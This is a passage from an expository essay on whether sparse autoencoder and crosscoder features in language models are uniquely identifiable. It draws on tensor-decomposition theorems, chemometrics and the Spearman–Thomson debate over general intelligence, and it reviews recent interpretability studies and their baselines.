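Joseph Kruskal proved a more general theorem in 1977. The k-rank of a set of vectors is the largest number k such that *any* k of them are linearly independent. For an overcomplete dictionary it is the spark minus one. As Jiang and Sidiropoulos (2004), in *Kruskal's Permutation Lemma and the Identification of CANDECOMP/PARAFAC and Bilinear Models*, explain, a decomposition into r components is unique if

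k_A + k_S + k_P ≥ 2r + 2,

where the three terms are the k-ranks of the components' amounts, profiles and strengths. The worked example just meets the condition, with 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. With equal ratios, k_P drops to 1 and the condition fails.

Kruskal's theorem, unlike Harshman's, allows more components than dimensions, though not many more. For an array with *a* rows, *a* columns and *a* samples, *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) gives a limit of 3*a*/2 − 1 components. Suppose an SAE has 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions, and their activations are linearly independent over a large set of tokens. The theorem would then require measurements under at least 3,330 different conditions.

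Far fewer may be enough, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Jiang and Sidiropoulos derived an exact condition for the case in which one set of vectors, here the activations, is linearly independent. For each component, multiply its profile by its list of strengths to form a table. The decomposition is unique exactly when no combination of two or more of these tables is itself the product of one profile and one list of strengths. If two components have the same list of strengths p, for example, then

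s₁p + s₂p = (s₁ + s₂)p,

so the condition fails. Counting dimensions suggests that, for typical directions in d dimensions and K conditions, up to (d − 1)(K − 1) components can be unique. Seven conditions would then be enough for 4,096 latents. Crowded directions need more, and eight latents that tile a circle would need eight conditions.

Nonnegativity can help where Kruskal's condition fails. Lovitz and Petrov had already replaced k-ranks with the ordinary dimensions of subsets of components, in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021). For every set of n ≥ 2 components, let β be the sum over the three kinds of vectors of the dimension they span minus one. The decomposition is unique if β is always at least 2n − 1. In September 2026, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering*, relaxed this to

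β + τ ≥ 2n − 1,

where τ measures how much the zeros in nonnegative components restrict the alternatives. Wang and Yuan show how to calculate τ exactly, and they give examples of unique decompositions that the earlier conditions miss.

For a single table, their condition requires every component to have both a pure sample and a channel of its own, the same two requirements that gave a unique answer in the original two-channel example. Unlike Kruskal's and Harshman's theorems, the new theorem requires nonnegative directions, so it doesn't apply to SAEs.

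### Peaks that move

All these theorems assume that a component keeps the same profiles and changes only in strength. Chromatography often violates this assumption because a compound can leave the column slightly earlier or later in each run. If its peak is (1, 2, 1, 0) in one run and (0, 1, 2, 1) in the next, neither list is a multiple of the other, so PARAFAC would need two components to fit this one compound exactly.

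Schneide, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking new capabilities in the analysis of GC×GC-TOFMS data*, avoid the problem with a Fourier transform, which splits a peak into waves. Shifting the peak changes where the waves start but not their amplitudes. Both peaks in the example have the amplitudes 4, 2, 0 and 2. The method requires these amplitudes to stay proportional across runs and then restores each peak's position. In tests on simulated and real data, it gave unique solutions and was more robust to noise than MCR-ALS and a flexible version of PARAFAC. But the method works because chemists know how the peaks move, and SAE researchers have no comparable rule for features whose directions change.

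### Different groups of people and different texts

PARAFAC needs the same rows in every sample. In *PARAFAC*, Harshman and Lundy (1994) distinguish "system variation," in which all of a factor's amounts rise or fall by the same proportion, from "object variation," in which each person or object changes in its own way. Only system variation fits the three-way model directly. For other data, they suggest fitting the covariance matrices of several groups, which need not contain the same people.

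In one group, the earlier verbal and mathematical factors both have variance one and stay uncorrelated under any rotation. In a second group, the verbal factor has twice the variance of the mathematical one, and rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives them a correlation of 1/3. Only the original axes are uncorrelated in both groups. Comparing the groups therefore identifies these axes even when the factors are Gaussian, a case ICA cannot separate.

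The same method could be tried on a language model's activations for code and for ordinary prose. If the features are uncorrelated within each kind of text, the covariance matrices are

C₁ = SᵀV₁S, C₂ = SᵀV₂S,

where V₁ and V₂ are diagonal matrices of variances. The eigenvectors of C₁C₂⁻¹ are then the feature directions, provided that every feature has a different variance ratio. Repeating the calculation with French and prose should give the same directions. This test would need no SAE training and no seeds, but its assumptions are demanding. Features would have to be uncorrelated within every kind of text and could not outnumber the dimensions. If the two sets of directions disagreed, the test wouldn't reveal which assumption had failed.

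### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE that reads several layers or models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the design. Each latent has one activation per token but a separate decoder direction for each layer, so two layers give

X₁ = AS₁, X₂ = AS₂.

This resembles the two-sample model, but S₁ and S₂ can have entirely different directions. Placing the tables side by side therefore gives the original equation with more channels, [X₁ X₂] = A[S₁ S₂], and any invertible T still cancels. The extra channels can reduce overcompleteness, since eight layers of GPT-2 Small provide 6,144 numbers per token, but they don't supply the eigenvectors that made the chemists' answer unique.

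To gain that advantage, a crosscoder would have to give each latent one direction and let only its strength vary by layer. Some features do keep nearly the same direction across many consecutive layers, according to earlier work that Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) cite in *fmxcoders*. The features' strengths would also have to change in different proportions, because features that pass through the layers unchanged all have the same ratio of strengths between layers. Training checkpoints are a less promising source of repeated measurements. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports that features' directions rotate as a model trains.

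Demou and colleagues found that ordinary crosscoders make little use of the extra layers. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight layers of each of four language models. A latent's decoder directions had similar lengths across layers, but when they removed one layer at a time from the input, they found that the latent's activation typically depended on only about two layers. The training objective allows this because it scores each layer's reconstruction separately.

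Their alternative builds the weights for all layers from a small shared set of factors and randomly hides layers during training. It reduced reconstruction error by 25% to 50% and roughly doubled the number of layers on which a latent depended. Some of this increase is expected because hiding layers trains the latents to tolerate the kind of disruption the measure uses. On benchmarks that use latents to recognize known classes, the version that shared factors but did not hide layers scored best on all four models. Sharing weights therefore seems to explain most of the improvement.

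These results come from one training run per model and design, so they don't show whether shared factors improve agreement between seeds. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used three seeds and reported averages for measures such as sparsity and reconstruction, but very different dictionaries can produce similar averages.

Crosscoders that compare two models can also make a shared feature look specific to one model. In the loss function that Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives for this case, the sparsity penalty adds up the lengths of a latent's directions in both models, so training can lower the penalty by shrinking one direction to zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) studies such errors in a base model and its chat version. Its crosscoders start with the same weights for both models, so similar directions in the two models could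 partly reflect the shared start, as they did for archetypal SAEs.

### Differences between paired texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* comes closer to the chemists' approach. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) decomposes the difference between the activations for two texts. Concepts that are equally strong in both texts cancel out, so only the concepts that vary need linearly independent directions. The other concepts can far outnumber the dimensions of the activation space.

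The paper proves that the directions are unique up to order and scale if the differences are as sparse as possible, their strengths vary continuously, and the pairs are sufficiently diverse. The pairs are diverse enough if, for each varying concept, the pairs that leave it fixed together change every other varying concept. No concept has to change alone. With three concepts, it is enough that some pairs change the first and second, some the second and third, and some the first and third.

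In principle, this could separate nested features. "Dog" never occurs without "animal," but a text about a dog and one about a cat may differ only in "dog," and a text about a cat and one about a chair may differ only in "animal." Such pairs would meet the diversity condition even though the supports are nested. This application is a derivation, and it requires "animal" to be equally strong for dogs and cats. If "animal" always changed with "dog," the condition would fail.

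The experiments measured how well the latents correlate with concept labels on Gemma 2 2B, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Data | SSAE | Gemma Scope SAE | Best other SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Gender in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The large advantage on correlated concepts fits the theory, because ordinary SAEs tend to mix such concepts. The gain was small on the three real-world data sets in the table, and the score for biographies varied by about 0.2 between runs. The theory assumes that the number of latents equals the number of varying concepts. When the SSAEs had more latents, the scores fell substantially, although steering became more accurate. The scores measure agreement with labels, so they are only indirect evidence of agreement between dictionaries.

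### Interventions and labels

Engineers who monitor machines can create a known fault and record how the sensors respond. BahooToroody and Abaei (2026), in *Identifiability of degradation severities from condition-monitoring records*, calculated how much ambiguity such labels remove. For K faults, of which L have labels, the remaining solutions have

K² − L(K − 1)

free parameters. With three faults, each new label reduces the number from nine to seven, five and finally three, which are just the scales. As in an SAE, the amounts are nonnegative but the directions can have negative entries. In an example with a fouled cooler and a clogged filter, labeling only the cooler fault determines the trend of the clogging, as the complementarity theorem would suggest, but not how badly the cooler is fouled.

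Labels would remove ambiguity slowly in a large network. With 768 independent features, 100 labels would eliminate 13% of the free parameters. BahooToroody and Abaei also require fixed directions and independent confirmation that no other fault is present during an intervention, but nobody can confirm that changing a word in a text changes only one feature.

Interventions inside the network don't need labels, but they depend on the proposed decomposition. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) splits weight matrices into simple parts and requires that, on each input, removing any combination of the inactive parts leaves the network's output unchanged. Removing a part sets its strength to zero and leaves the others fixed, which resembles the chemists' change from P₁ to P₂. But the chemists' second sample changes the amounts of real compounds, while the researcher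 removes parts that the method has proposed, and a different decomposition would have different parts to remove. The effect on the output can rule out some decompositions, but it doesn't guarantee that only one remains.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) also starts from the fact that a weight matrix has many decompositions. It narrows the choice by decomposing weights and activations together, so that each part of the weights reads or writes particular activation features. This adds a constraint, but the eigenvector argument doesn't apply because this isn't a repeated measurement with fixed directions and changing strengths.

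### Agreement between transcoders

Transcoders can be used to test directly whether a second source of data makes training runs agree. A transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward layer, one of the blocks of neurons in a language model, and predicts the layer's output using sparse latents. It therefore uses two sets of activations. However, each latent has separate input and output directions, and nothing corresponds to the changing strengths in the chemists' data.

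*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared pairs of transcoders that differed only in seed. Only about 22,000 latents in a dictionary of a million, or roughly 2%, were stable by much the same criterion as Paulo and Belrose's. In most settings, more than half of the stable latents matched individual neurons of the original layer.

A neuron's nonlinearity can explain this result. Rotating a set of neurons generally changes what the layer computes, so the network's structure sets some axes apart from others. The stable latents that match neurons therefore correspond to real units of the network, but researchers could have read those units directly from its weights. Changing the sparsity mechanism can improve agreement without a second source. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that SAEs with JumpReLU, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero,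 were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs.

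## Stable factors that match no single cause

A decomposition can be unique and come out the same in every new dataset even if its components are not real causes. Psychologists met this problem in the dispute over general intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman compared children's performance in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and pitch discrimination, and found that all the correlations between them were positive. He concluded that one general ability, g, contributes to every test, along with an ability specific to that test.

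If only g connects the tests, the correlation between two of them is the product of their loadings on g:

r₁₂ = l₁l₂.

Three tests are then enough to determine the loadings, apart from sign, because l₁² = r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃. With a single factor, there is also nothing to rotate. People's scores on g are still indeterminate, but every psychologist who fits this model to the same correlations gets the same loadings.

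### Many small causes

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced the same pattern with dice. Each "test score" was the total of a set of dice, and some sets overlapped. If two tests use n₁ and n₂ dice and share s of them, their correlation is

r = s/√(n₁n₂).

Thomson designed ten such tests from 145 dice. 109 of the dice belonged to one test each, and none of the other 36 belonged to more than five. Two of the tests used 20 and 21 dice and shared five, which gives a correlation of 0.244. The correlations between the ten tests differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a set with a true general factor, so a psychologist would need more than 1,000 people to tell the two sets apart. Thomson and some students threw 5,220 dice to simulate a class of 36 boys. Spearman's criterion, which should be close to 1 if there is a general factor, was 1.04.

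Thomson had chosen the overlaps by hand, but in later work he argued that chance would produce them. Suppose the mind contains N independent causes of equal size, and two tests draw shares p and q of them at random. The tests use pN and qN causes and share pqN on average, so their expected correlation is

pqN/√(pN · qN) = √(pq).

This is exactly a one-factor model with loadings √p and √q. If the shares are p = 0.64 and q = 0.49, the loadings are 0.8 and 0.7 and the correlation is 0.56. The actual overlap varies by chance, but the correlation typically deviates by only √((1 − p)(1 − q)/N), which is 0.04 with 100 causes and 0.004 with 10,000.

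In this model, the factor corresponds to the sum of all N causes. A test that uses a share p of the causes correlates with that sum at pN/√(pN · N) = √p, and this correlation is the test's loading. But no single cause behaves like g, and a larger sample of people would only make the estimates of these loadings more precise.

### The defense of g

Thomson wrote in 1916 that the existence of general ability remained an open question, and his later position varied. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) reports that he compared factors to a cost-of-living index, but conceded in an obituary of Spearman that "Probably there is a general factor of intelligence." He dropped similar concessions from the last edition of his textbook.

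Tredoux defends g by arguing that Thomson's theory assumes what it is supposed to replace, because a cause that can help with any test is already a small piece of general ability, and the shares p and q are loadings under another name. This is a good reply to Thomson's claim that chance alone explains the pattern, since chance doesn't explain why one test draws a larger share than another. It is less effective against the dice experiment, in which no cause entered more than half of the tests. And for a researcher trying to find g in the brain, a sum of thousands of separate causes is still very different from one ability.

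Tredoux also objects that hard problems often require steps in a certain order, so the mind could not solve them just by using more causes. This objection is about how the mind works rather than whether the correlations fit.

Other defenders looked for testable predictions. Eysenck (1987) reasoned that a test's loading on g should be proportional to the number of causes it uses. (In the derivation above, the squared loading is proportional to that number.) Tredoux reports that Eysenck found the theory unlikely given data from reaction times and other elementary tasks, while Arthur Jensen considered it too vague to falsify directly. Nobody knows how to count the causes that a test uses, though doing so would settle the matter.

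*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived the theory. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply very different accounts of the brain. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests a way to tell them apart without using correlations. With a single factor, people's expected scores lie along a line, whereas with more causes than tests they can lie anywhere. This method would probably fail if people also have a stable specific ability for each test, because those abilities would also move the expected scores off the line.

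### Metal boxes with known properties

Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, tested factor analysis on objects whose properties he knew. His data contained 11 measurements, such as volume, weight and surface area, for each of 63 metal boxes. Five of the measurements (length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound) determined the rest. A fictional analyst named Tom Swift, who knew nothing about geometry or metals, kept the components with eigenvalues above 1 and rotated them with varimax. He got three components, which explained 90.7% of the variance, and named them compactness, intensity and shortness.

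Surface area and volume had a correlation of 0.969 in Swift's results, so he could easily have treated them as the same property and been wrong about other boxes. A thin sheet, for example, can have the same surface area as a cube but a much smaller volume.

Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blame Swift's poor results on his choices as an analyst. Among other faults, he used principal components instead of a factor model, relied on the eigenvalue rule (which parallel analysis improves on), forced the components to be uncorrelated, and applied a linear method to variables that are products of others, such as volume. They argue that factor analysis can give clear and meaningful results when analysts make these decisions carefully.

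Armstrong's own results partly support them. With four components instead of three, Swift found thickness, length, width and "intensity," which combined density and price. Taking logarithms would also have made volume and weight linear, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, but not surface area. Density and price were combined partly because the sample contained only nine metals, and gold was both the densest and by far the most expensive. A rotation that allows correlated factors might help to separate the two properties, and so would more metals.

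Better methods can therefore prevent some of Armstrong's errors, but they would not have helped with Thomson's dice. The one-factor model fits those data almost perfectly, and the mistake is to interpret the factor as a single cause.

### A latent for the sum of many features

A sparse autoencoder can make a similar sum look like a single feature. Suppose 25 features have perpendicular directions and are always active together with strength 1, perhaps on legal contracts. A single latent pointing along their sum reconstructs them perfectly with an activation of 5, while 25 separate latents would need activations totaling 25. Every type of sparsity penalty favors the single latent, so training runs would consistently learn it, even though its cosine similarity with each true feature is only 0.2. The label "legal contracts" would also predict very well when the latent is active.

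It is reasonable to treat features that always occur together as one feature if the rest of the network uses only their sum. But if later layers use some of the 25 directions separately, the latent hides distinctions that the network makes. This example is derived rather than observed, but it shows why agreement between runs and a good label are not enough to establish that a latent matches a single cause.

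### Plausible explanations for untrained networks

Researchers usually label latents automatically. A language model reads texts on which a latent is active and writes an explanation, and a test then scores how well that explanation predicts the latent's activity. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether these scores would fall if the network had learned nothing.

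They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the trained network with several random versions. One had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred, so that it had no consistent representation. They scored explanations for 100 latents per SAE.

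In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. The explanations for the random networks were often correct. For example, one latent in a random network was active on the word "papers," and its explanation mentioned that word.

A random network can produce such latents because text itself is sparse. If an input is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives a sum of a few new directions:

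W(Dz) = (WD)z.

The code z is unchanged, so an SAE can recover properties of the text that the network merely passes along. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random layers can make data look sparser than it was, but they don't claim to know which effect matters more.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, and some latents responded to many different tokens but still had accurate explanations. In random networks, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. An average explanation score doesn't show this difference because single-word latents are easy to explain.

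The result also depends on the network. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had found that explanation scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones.

A random network is a good control for testing whether a latent depends on training. Passing this test does not show that the latent is a single feature, because the sum of 25 learned features would also pass.

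### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three baselines:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values;
- a nearly frozen decoder, whose directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values;
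- a frozen encoder, whose random vectors largely determine which inputs activate each latent, while training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
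| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing here uses the single latent that best identifies a concept, and guessing would score 0.50. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one is likely to track the concept by chance. Explanations also scored almost as high with the nearly frozen decoder (0.88) as with full training (0.90).

No single baseline comes close to trained SAEs on every measure, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match them is somewhat too strong. Across two SAE types, two language models and three layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, some of the differences that weren't significant may still be real.

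The nearly frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still move far enough toward a true feature to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder can also learn freely, and it determines when a latent is active, which is all that an explanation has to predict. The frozen encoder is therefore a stricter control for explanations, and about 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

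The experiment shows that a high score means little without a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves, and they recommend reporting the gap between any new design and all three baselines.

### Data with known features

Synthetic data, like Armstrong's boxes, let researchers compare what a method recovers directly with the truth. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, with an average of 20 active in each, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

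When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and nested SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found three of the 3,200 at a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find the features, and the other designs failed at the search. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

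TopK SAEs also came closest to the true directions when Korznikov and colleagues used SynthSAEBench, and nested SAEs did worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found on the same benchmark that nested SAEs were best at detecting when features are active. The two studies measured different things and trained their SAEs differently, so a ranking from one synthetic test may not hold in another. TopK didn't keep its advantage on Gemma, where its frozen baselines again came close to the trained version.

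A synthetic benchmark can prove that a method fails even on data that suit it. Success is harder to interpret, because its data are constructed as sums of separate features, and whether the same is true of a real network is part of what researchers want to find out. Adding data without such features would show how often a method returns features that don't exist.

### Changing a latent

Supporters of SAEs can reply that latents have predictable effects. If raising a latent's activation changes the model's behavior as the latent's label suggests, the latent is more than a convenient summary of the data.

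Interventions could also help decide between Spearman and Thomson. If a course raised g by one standard deviation, scores on the two tests in the example would rise by 0.8 and 0.7 standard deviations. A course that strengthened only one of Thomson's causes would raise scores only on the tests that use it. But a course that strengthened every cause slightly would raise all scores in proportion to their loadings, just as a rise in g would. An intervention on a sum of causes can therefore have exactly the effects predicted for a single cause.

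The editing scores in the table raise a similar problem. In that test, a researcher replaces some latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo," using a procedure trained on examples to choose which latents to replace. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris. The edit can succeed if the chosen latents together add up to the right change, whatever each one represents. This may be why a nearly frozen decoder does as well as a trained one. In a later layer of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test barely distinguished them.

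More specific interventions provide better evidence. Chanin and colleagues' experiment on the "short" latent identified which part of its direction mattered. A researcher could test any latent similarly, by comparing it with its suspected parts and with random directions of the same length. Even then, an effect doesn't prove that the network normally uses that direction, as Makelov and colleagues' example showed.

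### Useful without being unique

A decomposition can also be useful when it isn't unique or its components don't match single causes. A school can use a general intelligence score to predict grades whether Spearman or Thomson was right. A company can use labeled examples to test whether a latent detects spam, even if it doesn't know whether the network has a spam feature. It should also compare the latent with simpler methods, because Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which other approaches did better than SAEs on practical tasks.

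Other uses depend on whether the factor matches a single cause. Someone looking for the biological basis of g would search for one mechanism under Spearman's theory and for thousands under Thomson's. An auditor who relies on one latent to detect deception has a similar problem, because even if the latent detects known examples well, the model may also represent deception elsewhere.
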